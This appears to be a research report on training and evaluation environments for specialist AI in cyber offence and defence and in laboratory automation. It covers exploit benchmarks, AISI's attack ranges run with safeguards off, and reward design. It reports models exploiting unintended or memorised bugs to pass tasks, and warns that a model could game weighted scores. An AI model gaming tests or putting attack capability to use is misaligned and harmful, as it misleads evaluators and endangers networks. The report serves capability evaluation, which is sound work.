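Someone reproducing a known bug already knows that the program contains it and has a description of its type and location. A security team examining its own software usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has no verifier to confirm that the search is complete. Defenders also have to decide which faults matter, repair them without breaking anything else, and persuade customers to update. Attackers have to get through several systems while other people try to stop them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from CTF challenges to simulated attacks with many steps as models improved.

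The archives are also skewed towards faults that software can detect automatically. OSS-Fuzz mainly records crashes and memory errors. It would probably never record the web shop's double discount, because the program charges the wrong price without crashing. Only 21 of CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges are about websites.

Some newer tests give models less help. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) measures how many bugs models can find across 43 open-source projects without any information about the known ones. The original plan was to have models trigger one particular bug in each task. Crashes can still be detected automatically in an open-ended search, so it can have a verifier for bugs that cause them.

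Other tests give the model a known bug and require it to write an exploit, which uses the bug to take control of the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's results on two of these tests in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. ExploitBench has 41 repaired bugs from V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Every model tested could trigger the bugs, but only recent ones got further. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model in the same harness did so in any case. On ExploitGym, which has 898 bugs, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

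Triggering a bug is evidently much easier than exploiting it, and a model that is good at triggering bugs can be nearly useless at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also treats finding and exploiting as separate skills, and says Mythos's large advance was mainly in exploiting. None of this directly measures how much training on bug reproduction helps with exploiting bugs. To measure that, someone would have to train one copy of a model on reproduction tasks, then test it and an untrained copy on exploitation.

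ExploitGym took its bugs from OSS-Fuzz, V8 and Linux, so the public archives can supply harder tasks too, but these are more difficult to score. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on ExploitGym, and in 69 cases a judge found that it had used a different bug from the intended one. Those attacks still worked, but a task that accepted them would reward a different skill from the one it was meant to teach. OpenAI found the public grader for another test, SEC-bench Pro, too inaccurate and added an agent to examine how the model had reached its answer. Xiaomi had rejected that kind of judge for simpler tasks.

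Old bugs may also make models look better than they are. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model learned about some of the bugs during training. In one task it failed to use the bug it was given, then recalled another published bug and used that. OpenAI built a second version of the test from bugs disclosed after the model's training data ended. Penligent, a security company that reprints OpenAI's launch figures, gives scores on this version of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the drop from 100% may come from scoring, because the original test gives partial credit and OpenAI describes the newer one as measuring complete success. Memory of the bugs can't explain Astra's large improvement over Sol on the newer test.

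Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, an outside company's test on real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. In OpenAI's own tests, it produced a working exploit for the official version of a well-protected browser, which took 41 hours in total and up to 64 helper agents. A training group of 16 such rollouts would take nearly two days even if they all ran at once, so computing power could become the limit at this level before tasks do.

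### Did the skill come from cyber training?

If models become good at security just by learning to program, a specialist doesn't need cyber environments. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, supports this explanation by attributing the model's cyber capabilities to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's security researchers as calling them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and adds that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have them.

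One researcher doubts this, and suspects in the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic gave the model serious reinforcement learning on cyber tasks. Anthropic knows what it trained on, but outsiders can't inspect the training data. Ordinary coding tasks can also include repairing security faults, so the distinction between general and cyber training may be unclear.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the company's first trained directly to identify vulnerabilities. It scored 77.6% on OpenAI's CTF test, up from 67.4% for the previous coding model. But its score on Terminal-Bench, a more general test, rose even more, from 64.0% to 77.3%, so the CTF gain could have come from the cyber training, better general skills, or both.

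Small open models provide clearer evidence that coding practice alone isn't always enough. Besides Qwen3, Cyber-Zero tested two models that other researchers had trained to repair software. Before any cyber training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the CTF challenges and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 12.7%. Comparable Qwen2.5 models without the repair training solved 10.8% and 23.2%, so training on one kind of coding task had apparently made the repair models worse at using other tools. After training on Cyber-Zero's simulated rollouts, the repair models solved 16.7% and 26.3%.

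Some of that recovery may have come from learning to use the harness, since a score of zero suggests the smaller model could barely operate it. But Xiaomi's distilled Qwen model could already use tools, and reinforcement learning on cyber tasks still raised its score on the company's own cyber test by half. Cyber tasks therefore seem worthwhile for a firm with a small model. Anthropic's account suggests that a firm able to start from a much stronger coding model would need fewer of them, although that model's developer would have paid for coding environments.

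## Network attack and defence in simulators and test networks

Public archives supply faults in single programs, but an attack on a company usually involves many machines, and people try to stop it. To train an agent to attack or defend a network, a builder needs a whole network, ordinary users active on it, and an opponent. Few companies would publish a copy of their network, because doing so would help attackers.

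Suppose the company behind the web shop has a payment server, a customer database and 30 office laptops. One night, somebody opens the database from a sales laptop. A defending agent could disconnect the laptop, which would stop an intruder but also a salesperson working late. The agent has to decide from incomplete records and may not find out for weeks whether it was right.

Builders can imitate network attack and defence in two ways. An abstract simulator is a program that keeps a list of imaginary machines and uses simple rules to work out which ones an attacker has taken over. It is fast and cheap, but it leaves out most of what happens on a real network. A test network, also called a cyber range, runs real operating systems and software, usually in virtual machines. It is much more realistic, but it is slow, expensive to build and awkward to reset, because every machine has to return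 to the same starting point together.

Most research on automated defence uses simulators. In CAGE 2, a popular one with 13 machines, the defender receives 52 bits of information at each step and picks one of 145 actions, such as restoring a particular machine. The agents are usually small neural networks that start with no knowledge and learn by making millions of moves. Unlike language models, they can't read an unfamiliar log or type a command. But a language model is far too slow to make millions of moves, and choosing from a fixed menu would give it little practice with a security team's real tools. Research on simulators is therefore more useful for designing environments than for predicting how well an open-weight model would learn in them.

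### Speed and realism in NetForge RL

*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator with a full and a reduced version. An attacker tries to take over a network of 15 to 30 machines, while three defenders each guard one zone. In the full version, events produce imitation Windows log records, mixed with records of harmless activity. The defenders receive a numerical summary of these records and have to work out what is happening. Actions take time, so a defender who acts early enough can isolate a machine before an attack on it finishes.

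The full version runs at about 144 steps a second on a laptop. The reduced version replaces the logs with a single alert score for each machine and reaches 250,000 steps a second. At those speeds, a training run of 2.5 million steps would take nearly five hours in the full version and ten seconds in the reduced one.

Most of this difference comes from running 4,096 copies of the reduced version at once. A single copy runs at only about 300 steps a second, roughly twice the speed of the full version. Jankowski doesn't present the two figures as a speed-up, because the versions do different work at each step.

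A defender trained in the reduced version can't transfer to the full one, because it learned to respond to alert scores that the full version doesn't provide. Jankowski recommends the reduced version only for finding errors in a training program and estimating how much computing power it will need. In a demonstration of about a minute, the defenders' average reward rose from 0.13 to 0.71, but this was in the reduced version, so it doesn't show that a defender can learn from the full version's logs. Jankowski has not checked either version against a real network.

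### What an environment has to get right

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of an online meeting in November 2025, where 25 specialists from universities, industry and government discussed what makes a good environment for training network defenders. Most of the writers work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and others are from Microsoft, the US National Security Agency and several universities.

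They divide the difference between a training environment and a real system into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the imitation network and the real one, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when a builder turns the network into a learning exercise by deciding what the agent can see and do, how to divide time into steps, and what to reward.

More realistic machines reduce only the virtualisation gap. A builder could copy the web shop's network perfectly and still give the agent a list of which machines an intruder controls. The agent would learn to rely on the list, which no real security team has. Workshop participants called such information "magic" observations.

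Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest version of the problem that preserves the real decisions, then checking the simulator against real machines before making it larger. They advise against relying on an attacker who always follows the same plan. The simulator also needs users who behave realistically, because without them an agent may learn to keep intruders out by blocking everybody.

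Builders should also justify the common practice of starting every rollout with a clean network and stopping after a fixed number of steps. Real networks don't restart, and an intruder may get in months or years before doing damage. An agent trained on short rollouts can't learn to prevent harm that would come after the rollout ends. But comparing a group of rollouts requires them all to start from the same state, which conflicts with realism.

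A defender trained in a simulator can be moved to real machines. A British defence research programme trained an agent in the PrimAITE simulator and transferred it to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that the transfer had some success after a lot of engineering work.

They also believe that the harder problem in automated defence is turning a defence task into something an agent can learn, and that learning algorithms are not the main bottleneck. This supports the view that environments are the limit here, but it is the opinion of people who build environments, presented at a workshop about environments. They did not test it by improving one input at a time.

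### How often published research goes wrong

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, looked for 11 common mistakes in 66 prominent papers that applied reinforcement learning to security. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. The table gives the percentage of papers with each mistake, rounded to whole numbers.

| Mistake | Clearly present | Partly present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
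| No proof that learning had levelled off before training stopped | 42 | 29 | 71 |
| Training settings missing | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| No study of how results vary between training runs | 58 | 9 | 67 |
| No allowance for information hidden from the agent | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Incomplete description of the environment | 6 | 53 | 59 |
| No allowance for changing conditions, such as new attacker behaviour | 35 | 20 | 55 |
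| Gains that may come from the environment's design instead of learning | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| No good reason for using reinforcement learning | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Oversimplified environment | 18 | 23 | 41 |
| Environment that misrepresents the security problem | 26 | 9 | 35 |
| Assumptions that real users could not meet | 15 | 14 | 29 |

The average of 5.8 mistakes per paper includes partial cases, and counting only clear ones lowers it to about three. Only 13 of the 66 papers were about defending networks or testing them by attack, so the percentages may be different for network simulators alone. Some of the mistakes are in how the work was reported, which can happen even when the environment itself is good.

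McFadden and colleagues showed how much such mistakes can matter using MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with its bugs fixed. They trained a defender against an attacker that heads straight for the most important server. The defender scored −19.0 against that attacker, where 0 is the best possible score, but −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way.

Training against both attackers made the defender less fragile but not much better overall. Its score against the second attacker rose to −79.2, while its score against the first fell to −40.2. Against a mixture of the two, it averaged −60.2, compared with −61.4 for the defender trained only on the direct attacker.

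The order of moves mattered almost as much. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it did so and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Real attackers don't take turns, so part of what this defender had learned was useless outside the simulator. A buyer who looked only at its training score would not notice the problem.

### Choosing what to reward

Builders usually give a defender a detailed reward, with penalties for each compromised machine and for disruptive actions. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared this with simpler rewards in MiniCAGE and in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator. They trained 25 defenders for each combination of settings and tested each defender 1,000 times. The table gives the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better.

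| Reward at each step | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the network is secure | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| +1 if the network is secure, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| Detailed penalties, including for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |

The worst outcome is the loss of every machine in Yawning Titan and disruption of the most important server in MiniCAGE.

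The simple positive reward works partly because a defender starts with a secure network, so it earns the reward immediately and can learn what makes the reward stop. An attacker starts far from its goal, so a similar reward would give it nothing to learn from at first. If only the worst outcome is punished, the signal disappears later in training, because that outcome becomes rare as the defender improves. Much the same happens when every rollout in a group passes.

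The advantage of simple rewards was large in Yawning Titan but small in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two. In the worst 5% of MiniCAGE results, defenders with the simplest reward had 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for those with the detailed reward. Defenders with the simplest reward also let the attacker disrupt the most important server more often, 0.28 times per rollout compared with 0.03, but let it gain high-level control of far fewer other important machines. A hospital that mainly needs to protect one server might therefore prefer the detailed reward. Somebody who knows the organisation has to make that choice, which is one reason a generic environment may not be enough.

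The attacker's timing had an even larger effect. In a 50-machine network with the best reward, an average of 0.90 machines were compromised when the attacker always moved first, but 18.04 when the order was random. Bates and colleagues used about 1,478 processor days for the whole study, which is feasible for a university because the agents are small. They did not test the defenders on real machines. Bates, Hicks and McFadden each worked on more than one of the three publications discussed here, so the publications do not independently confirm the same problems.

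### General models on AISI's test networks

AISI has taken the more expensive approach of building networks of real machines, which it uses to evaluate language models as attackers, not to train them. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Ghanem explains that the institute moved beyond public CTF challenges partly because they lack realism, have limited complexity and poorly represent defenders' monitoring.

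One of its networks, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

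AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest so far, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of successful runs and the median time and cost of using the model.

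| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways, taken from AISI's technical report, in which the test was easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. The network had automatic protection software, but no security team or AI defender responded to the attack. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. One of Windows' standard protections was off for technical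 reasons, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

The lack of defenders matters most here, because Zero Energy shows that general models can carry out long attacks across many machines, but not that they can do so against an active opponent. It also doesn't test defence, and a model that can break into the web shop's network may still be bad at deciding whether to disconnect the sales laptop.

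### Did the models need networks to practise on?

These results seem to count against the need for specialist environments. OpenAI sells Astra as a general model, and it succeeded on a new network the first time AISI tested it, so it didn't need a training copy of that network.

It may still have trained on others. OpenAI mentions in general terms that it changed GPT-6 Astra's pretraining data and how it graded answers during reinforcement learning, but it has not disclosed the environments it used. It had already trained an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, directly to find vulnerabilities. Test networks are also for sale. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones, and can run many copies at once. SpecterOps markets them for evaluation, but an AI company could use similar networks for training.

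As with Mythos, general progress in programming and reasoning may explain Astra's success. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find their own way in. According to Zorz, the models did original security research and built their own tools. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained the model on many private networks. If so, its success would show how valuable such environments are.

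The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show whether network environments are the limit, because OpenAI may have changed the model's size, data, training tasks and computing power all at once. A better test would give two copies of an open-weight model the same amount of further training, one on networks and the other on ordinary coding tasks. Both would then attack a network that neither had encountered. If the coding model did just as well, network environments would not be the limit for attack. Defence would need a separate experiment.

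### The cost of building and using a test network

Public prices for test networks are hard to find. Constantin reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. If three to ten people worked on it full time, at an assumed $150,000 a year each, their pay would come to roughly $190,000 to $625,000. This estimate leaves out machines, software licences and the government's security review. It is similar to the $300,000 that Barber and Denain report for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

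A builder can reuse one network for many tasks by changing the agent's starting point or goal. But an agent that trains repeatedly on one network may memorise it, so a training set would need several. NetForge RL can generate a new network for every rollout and keep some back for testing. With real machines, the builder has to install and check each new layout.

Running the models is also expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per rollout, a group of 16 rollouts on Zero Energy would cost about $2,700, compared with about $56 for a task in Xiaomi's training of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. An open-weight model on rented machines might cost less per token, but a less capable model would probably need more attempts. The $168 excludes the cost of the network, and 16 simultaneous rollouts would need 16 copies of it for most of a day.

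Even then, the model might learn nothing from the group. Sol never solved Zero Energy and the Astra models always did, so a score given only at the end would probably have produced no training signal for any of them. A builder could give credit for partial progress, as *Mastermind* does for single programs, or build networks that range from easy to hard. Both require more work from people who understand attacks, and one new generation of models can make the networks too easy.

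## Laboratory automation in simulation and with real experiments

Laboratory work is the hardest case for training by repeated attempts because experiments take time, consume materials and give results that vary from one attempt to the next. A laboratory also cannot restore a used chemical or a cracked dish, whereas the virtual machines in a test network can be returned to exactly the same starting point, even if the reset is slow.

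Even a simple task like pouring water is slow to repeat on real equipment. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pour 20 grams of water from one vessel into another, to within a gram. A language model controlled the arm by writing programs, and a balance measured the result. The first attempt took 21 minutes of programming and robot movement. At that speed, a group of 16 attempts would occupy the arm for nearly six hours, and somebody would have to empty one vessel, refill the other and put both back in place each time.

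### How long one update would take

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 used about 25,000 rollouts for each of its 30 updates. If every rollout were a real experiment, a laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need 25 days for one update and about two years for all 30. The expensive chips that train the model would be idle for most of that time.

Smaller batches would help. The table assumes 16 rollouts per task and 1,000 experiments a day.

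| Tasks per update | Experiments per update | Time per update | Time for 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,568 (main MiMo-V2.6 run) | 25,088 | 25 days | 2 years |
| 128 (Xiaomi's smaller test of its grader) | 2,048 | 2 days | 2 months |
| 16 | 256 | 6 hours | 8 days |

Thirty updates of 16 tasks each would take only eight days, but they would cover at most 480 tasks. Each update would also depend heavily on which tasks happened to be in it.

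Whether a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a day depends on what the agent is learning to do. A standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so a robot can test 96 mixtures at once. If the agent is learning to choose a mixture, each well can hold a separate attempt, and 11 plates a day are enough. If it is learning to operate the equipment, the whole plate is one attempt. Xu and colleagues' fastest pour took 8 minutes and 40 seconds, so an arm that never stopped could do about 166 a day. Their longest task, making and measuring a gel, took 3 hours and 39 minutes. Running it 1,000 times a day would require about 150 arms.

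Experiments are also expensive. Kourabi and Patel say a single biological experiment can take hours and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. Even at $100 each, the experiments for one MiMo-sized update would cost $2.5 million, almost as much as Xiaomi spent on computing for the larger model's entire reinforcement learning run. The language model would cost little by comparison. Xu and colleagues paid $2.30 in API fees for their fastest pour.

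The same procedure can give different results. In the gel task, the robot filled two moulds from one mixture, and the finished gels had electrical conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre. A verifier that required at least 1.0 would have accepted only one of them. Such errors average out in training, but only over many experiments. If individual measurements of a reaction's yield are typically off by 10 percentage points, telling a procedure with a true yield of 60% from one with 65% would take about 32 runs of each.

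### Getting more from fewer experiments

A single score at the end of a long experiment doesn't show which step went wrong. Kourabi and Patel suggest splitting the work into shorter tasks with their own rewards, or using a written scoring guide to judge the steps along the way. Xu and colleagues checked each step with ordinary laboratory instruments. After each step, the agent wrote down what it believed had happened before reading the balance, camera or other instrument. Xu and colleagues used these checks to guide the agent, but a trainer could also use them as rewards.

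A model can also learn more from each failure. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model write a reflection on what happened, then trains it to apply that reflection in future attempts. This improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 81% in complex multi-step environments and up to 11% on reasoning tasks with tools. These are best-case figures from computer tasks, so a laboratory might gain much less.

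Another option is to predict results instead of measuring them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies this to machine-learning research, where testing a proposal normally means training another model. A language model uses records of real experiments to predict how much each new proposal would help, and the prediction becomes the reward. A chemistry laboratory could do the same with its past results. But training would favour any proposal the predictor overrates, so the laboratory would still have to run some experiments to catch those errors.

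Scientists already have systems that reduce the number of experiments they need by choosing each one based on earlier results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces these systems to Adam and Eve, two robots that King helped build. Adam kept a list of competing explanations of how yeast genes work, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each explanation. Eve applied a similar approach to early drug discovery and became a model for today's self-driving laboratories, which select, run and analyse experiments within a defined field.

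These systems learn about yeast or drugs, but this does not make them better at laboratory work in general. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory that mixes four colours to match a target. An optimisation program adjusts ten settings, including the amount and strength of each colour. A few dozen trials might be enough to find a good recipe for one shade, but training an agent to set up and solve unfamiliar problems would require many different problems, each with its own trials.

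### Computer tasks about laboratory work

Scientists do much of their work at a computer, where each attempt costs little. In December 2024, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for biology, released Aviary, an early collection of training environments for such work. Its tasks included answering questions from research papers and working with DNA sequences. On several of them, agents built on small open models matched or beat agents built on the leading models of the time, and cost up to 100 times less to run. This suggests that a small specialist model can do well on tasks that a computer can score.

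Results from past experiments can provide the scores. FutureHouse's later chemistry model, ether0, used the Open Reaction Database, a public collection of chemical reactions, according to Kourabi and Patel. If a chemist has already recorded what a reaction produces, a program can check the answers from any number of rollouts against that record without repeating the reaction.

The supply of such records is uneven. Kourabi and Patel report that published results often disagree even on basic questions, but consider biology easier than some fields because it has more open data. The Protein Data Bank provided about 170,000 samples for training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Records also can't be used to score a proposal that nobody has tried. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile of a company that trains AI on its own experiments, argues that the most valuable facts in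 frontier science are missing from the literature because nobody has run the experiments.

Calculation can fill part of this gap, although a material with good computed properties may be impossible to make. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, models try to find new materials that could carry heat out of computer chips, and a program checks each candidate by computing its physical properties.

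| Model | New materials per run, by calculation | Materials with a plausible way to make them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0 |

If the calculation alone were the reward, the models would probably get better at proposing materials that nobody can make. Adding a check for a plausible manufacturing route would make the reward more useful, but almost every attempt would fail it at first. Kimi K3, one of the lower-scoring models, would apparently get no training signal from a reward that required both.

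### Simulated benches

A simulated lab bench lets an agent practise handling equipment without real equipment. Developers can start every rollout in a group from the same state, run many copies of the simulation at once and check the exact contents of every container.

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes an automated biology laboratory among its 11 kinds of physical task for language models. The laboratory has ten templates based on drug screening. For each new experiment, the simulator varies the starting liquids, the supplies, the position of the plate and the state of the equipment. It can also add faults, such as a blocked camera view, missing supplies, or a transfer that moves only some of the liquid.

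The model receives the scientific goal, the operations it may use, its recent results and its remaining budget. It can request camera views and take measurements with a simulated instrument, but it has no access to the true contents of the containers, the schedule of faults or the exact conditions for success. If a transfer may have gone wrong, the model has to check again before deciding whether to repeat it. This design avoids giving the agent information that no real user would have, a mistake that specialists in network defence warned about.

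The score combines six measures:

| What the program scores | Weight |
|---|---|
| Right amounts of liquid in the right places | 30% |
| Use of camera views to check the state of the bench | 20% |
| Recovery from faults | 15% |
| Economy with actions and supplies | 15% |
| Safety | 10% |
| Correct low-level commands | 10% |

An attempt that got none of the liquids right could in principle earn 70%. Dai and colleagues also define a strict pass, which requires every scientific goal, a clean pipette, the necessary camera evidence and no safety violation. However, their main results are averages of the weighted score, so an average of 80% does not mean the agent completed 80% of its experiments.

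| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 76.5 | n/a | 73.8 |
| Claude Code | n/a | 72.3 | n/a |
| Pi | 81.4 | 82.2 | 59.0 |
| Hermes | 85.2 | 77.9 | n/a |
| Factory Droid | 68.0 | 69.4 | n/a |

The choice of harness changed Sol's score by 17 points. Astra, which had broken into AISI's hardest test network when Sol could not, scored lower than Sol in both harnesses where the two were tested. Each combination of model and harness had only 10 to 30 cases, so small differences could easily be chance. The 22-point gap in the Pi harness is less likely to be, and it suggests that skill at operating computers doesn't translate directly into skill at lab work.

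Dai and colleagues used the simulator to test models, but its design would also suit training. A random seed fixes the starting conditions, so a trainer could start 16 rollouts with the same bench and faults. The partial score would separate good attempts from bad ones even if none earned a strict pass. But the trainer would have to change the score's weights, because a model could learn to collect points for camera checks and safety while neglecting the experiment.

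The starting model could also be a problem. Dai and colleagues tried Qwen 3.8 Max, which they describe as open-source, on four of their other tasks. It scored 80% at recognising partly hidden objects, the best of the four models tested, but zero on both Lego-building tasks. The closed models scored 40% to 80% on one of those, which asked for a structure that could do a particular job. A company that started from Qwen would need easier building tasks, or recordings from a stronger model, before reinforcement learning could help.

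Lego building and biology experiments both require precise handling. The models often failed to notice when bricks were a few millimetres out of place, even with several camera views. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in moving skills from simulation to real equipment. Instructions for carrying objects and finding their rough position often worked straight away, but gripping a plate or inserting it into an instrument required further practice on the real robot because small errors in the simulation mattered.

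Bai and colleagues also show how agents can reduce the work of building a simulated bench. A person supplies photographs of the laboratory, the equipment's model numbers where available, and access to its control software. Agents then find or build a 3D model of each device, add moving parts such as doors, and correct the layout using pictures from a camera on the robot. This produces a digital twin, a simulation of that one laboratory. The simulated devices accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agent can test a program in the twin and then send it to the laboratory.

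This could make private environments much cheaper for firms that want robots to handle equipment. The agents used the twin to plan robot movements in an experiment that prepared a 96-well plate, sealed it and loaded it into an instrument. A person supplied the starting information and approved the plan. The twin could show whether the arm would hit a door, but it could not predict how an untested chemical mixture would behave, so the laboratory still had to run the experiment to find out.

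Agents trained in simulation can sometimes control real machines. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a robot that learned obstacle-course skills in simulation and then used them in the real world. This shows that transfer is possible, but not that it would work in a laboratory, where small errors in loading a delicate instrument may matter more than small errors in a jump.

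### Companies that use real experiments as the reward

Periodic Labs has the most direct plan for training on physical results. Kourabi and Patel describe a loop in which models propose ideas, test them in increasingly realistic simulators and send the best to a laboratory, whose results become the reward. The company can start from an open-weight model and pretrain it further on the relevant science. Cheap simulators would remove most bad ideas, so the laboratory would test far fewer ideas than the models propose.

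Periodic's first experiments are fairly simple. a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs* says that robots will mix and heat powders in search of new superconductors, magnets and heat shields. The venture capital firm, which led Periodic's first funding round, writes that "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment". Experiments would test the model's own predictions, which training on scientific articles does not do. But nature provides only the result of an experiment, so Periodic still has to choose what to measure, distinguish a failed idea from a faulty experiment and decide how much each result should count.

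Investors have put large sums into this plan. SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) lists Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, among the backers of the first round. The company was later raising at least $500 million more, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*, an AI-written summary of a Forbes report.

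If Periodic spent the whole $300 million on experiments at $100 each, it could run three million, enough for about 120 updates of MiMo's size. At $1,000 each, it could run 300,000, enough for about 12. It also has to pay for buildings, robots, chips and staff. So even a very well-funded company can't train on real experiments the way Xiaomi trains on code. It needs simulators or methods that learn from fewer trials.

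Other companies are building laboratories for related purposes. According to Kourabi and Patel, Medra plans to install hundreds of robots and sell biological data to companies that train models, but does not plan to build large models itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* on an automated American laboratory for the chemistry work that drug developers now outsource to China. A laboratory like that could be a good business even if nobody trained a model on its results.

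If such companies sold experiments as a service, a specialist firm could rent laboratory time much as it rents chips. It would avoid the cost of building a laboratory but still pay for each experiment and for any equipment the laboratory lacked. Keeping the laboratory running may also take skilled labour. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories that work around the clock on subjects from batteries to cancer treatment.

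These plans and investments show that people expect real experiments to be valuable for training, but not that the training works. To show that, Periodic or another company would have to train a model on laboratory results and compare it with the same model before that training, on experiments new to both. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed changes to an experiment, received the results and tried again without human involvement. This is less demanding, since a model can do it by reading the results, without any change to its weights.

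### Agents that write laboratory instructions without special training

Several systems from 2026 use a general language model without further training. Angelopoulos and colleagues connected Anthropic's Claude models to the software that runs an automated laboratory. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the agent writes the instructions for the machines. The laboratory software then checks that the devices exist, the steps fit together and the settings are within allowed limits. It returns all the errors at once, and the agent corrects them and tries again.

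Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the agent in three simulated laboratories, for chemistry, biology and materials science, and report that it succeeded at the first attempt 97% of the time. That figure comes from 65 trials of four requests, which all appear to involve mixing colours in one of those laboratories. The agent produced correct instructions in 33 of 35 trials of the main request, usually within about three minutes, and in all 30 trials of the other three. One failure was a missing line of code, and in the other the agent told the machines to mix colours without first fetching a beaker.

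The forgotten beaker shows that a structural check can miss a sequence that makes no sense, because each command may be valid by itself. The laboratory software could still be part of a verifier for training, since it can check thousands of sets of instructions without running an experiment. But a model that already succeeds 97% of the time has little left to learn from tasks this easy.

Harder tests have given much worse results. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which language models sent 607 sets of instructions to an automated chemistry laboratory, and experts judged only 24.9% of them executable. This figure and the 97% come from different models, tasks and definitions of success, so comparing them doesn't show how much any one difference matters, but the lower figure shows that 97% is not a general success rate for laboratory agents.

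### Storing skills instead of changing weights

An agent can also improve by keeping notes and programs from earlier attempts. In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a robot system that pours liquids and adjusts the properties of solutions. After each experiment, the system records what worked, what went wrong and which conditions applied. It looks up relevant records before the next experiment, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

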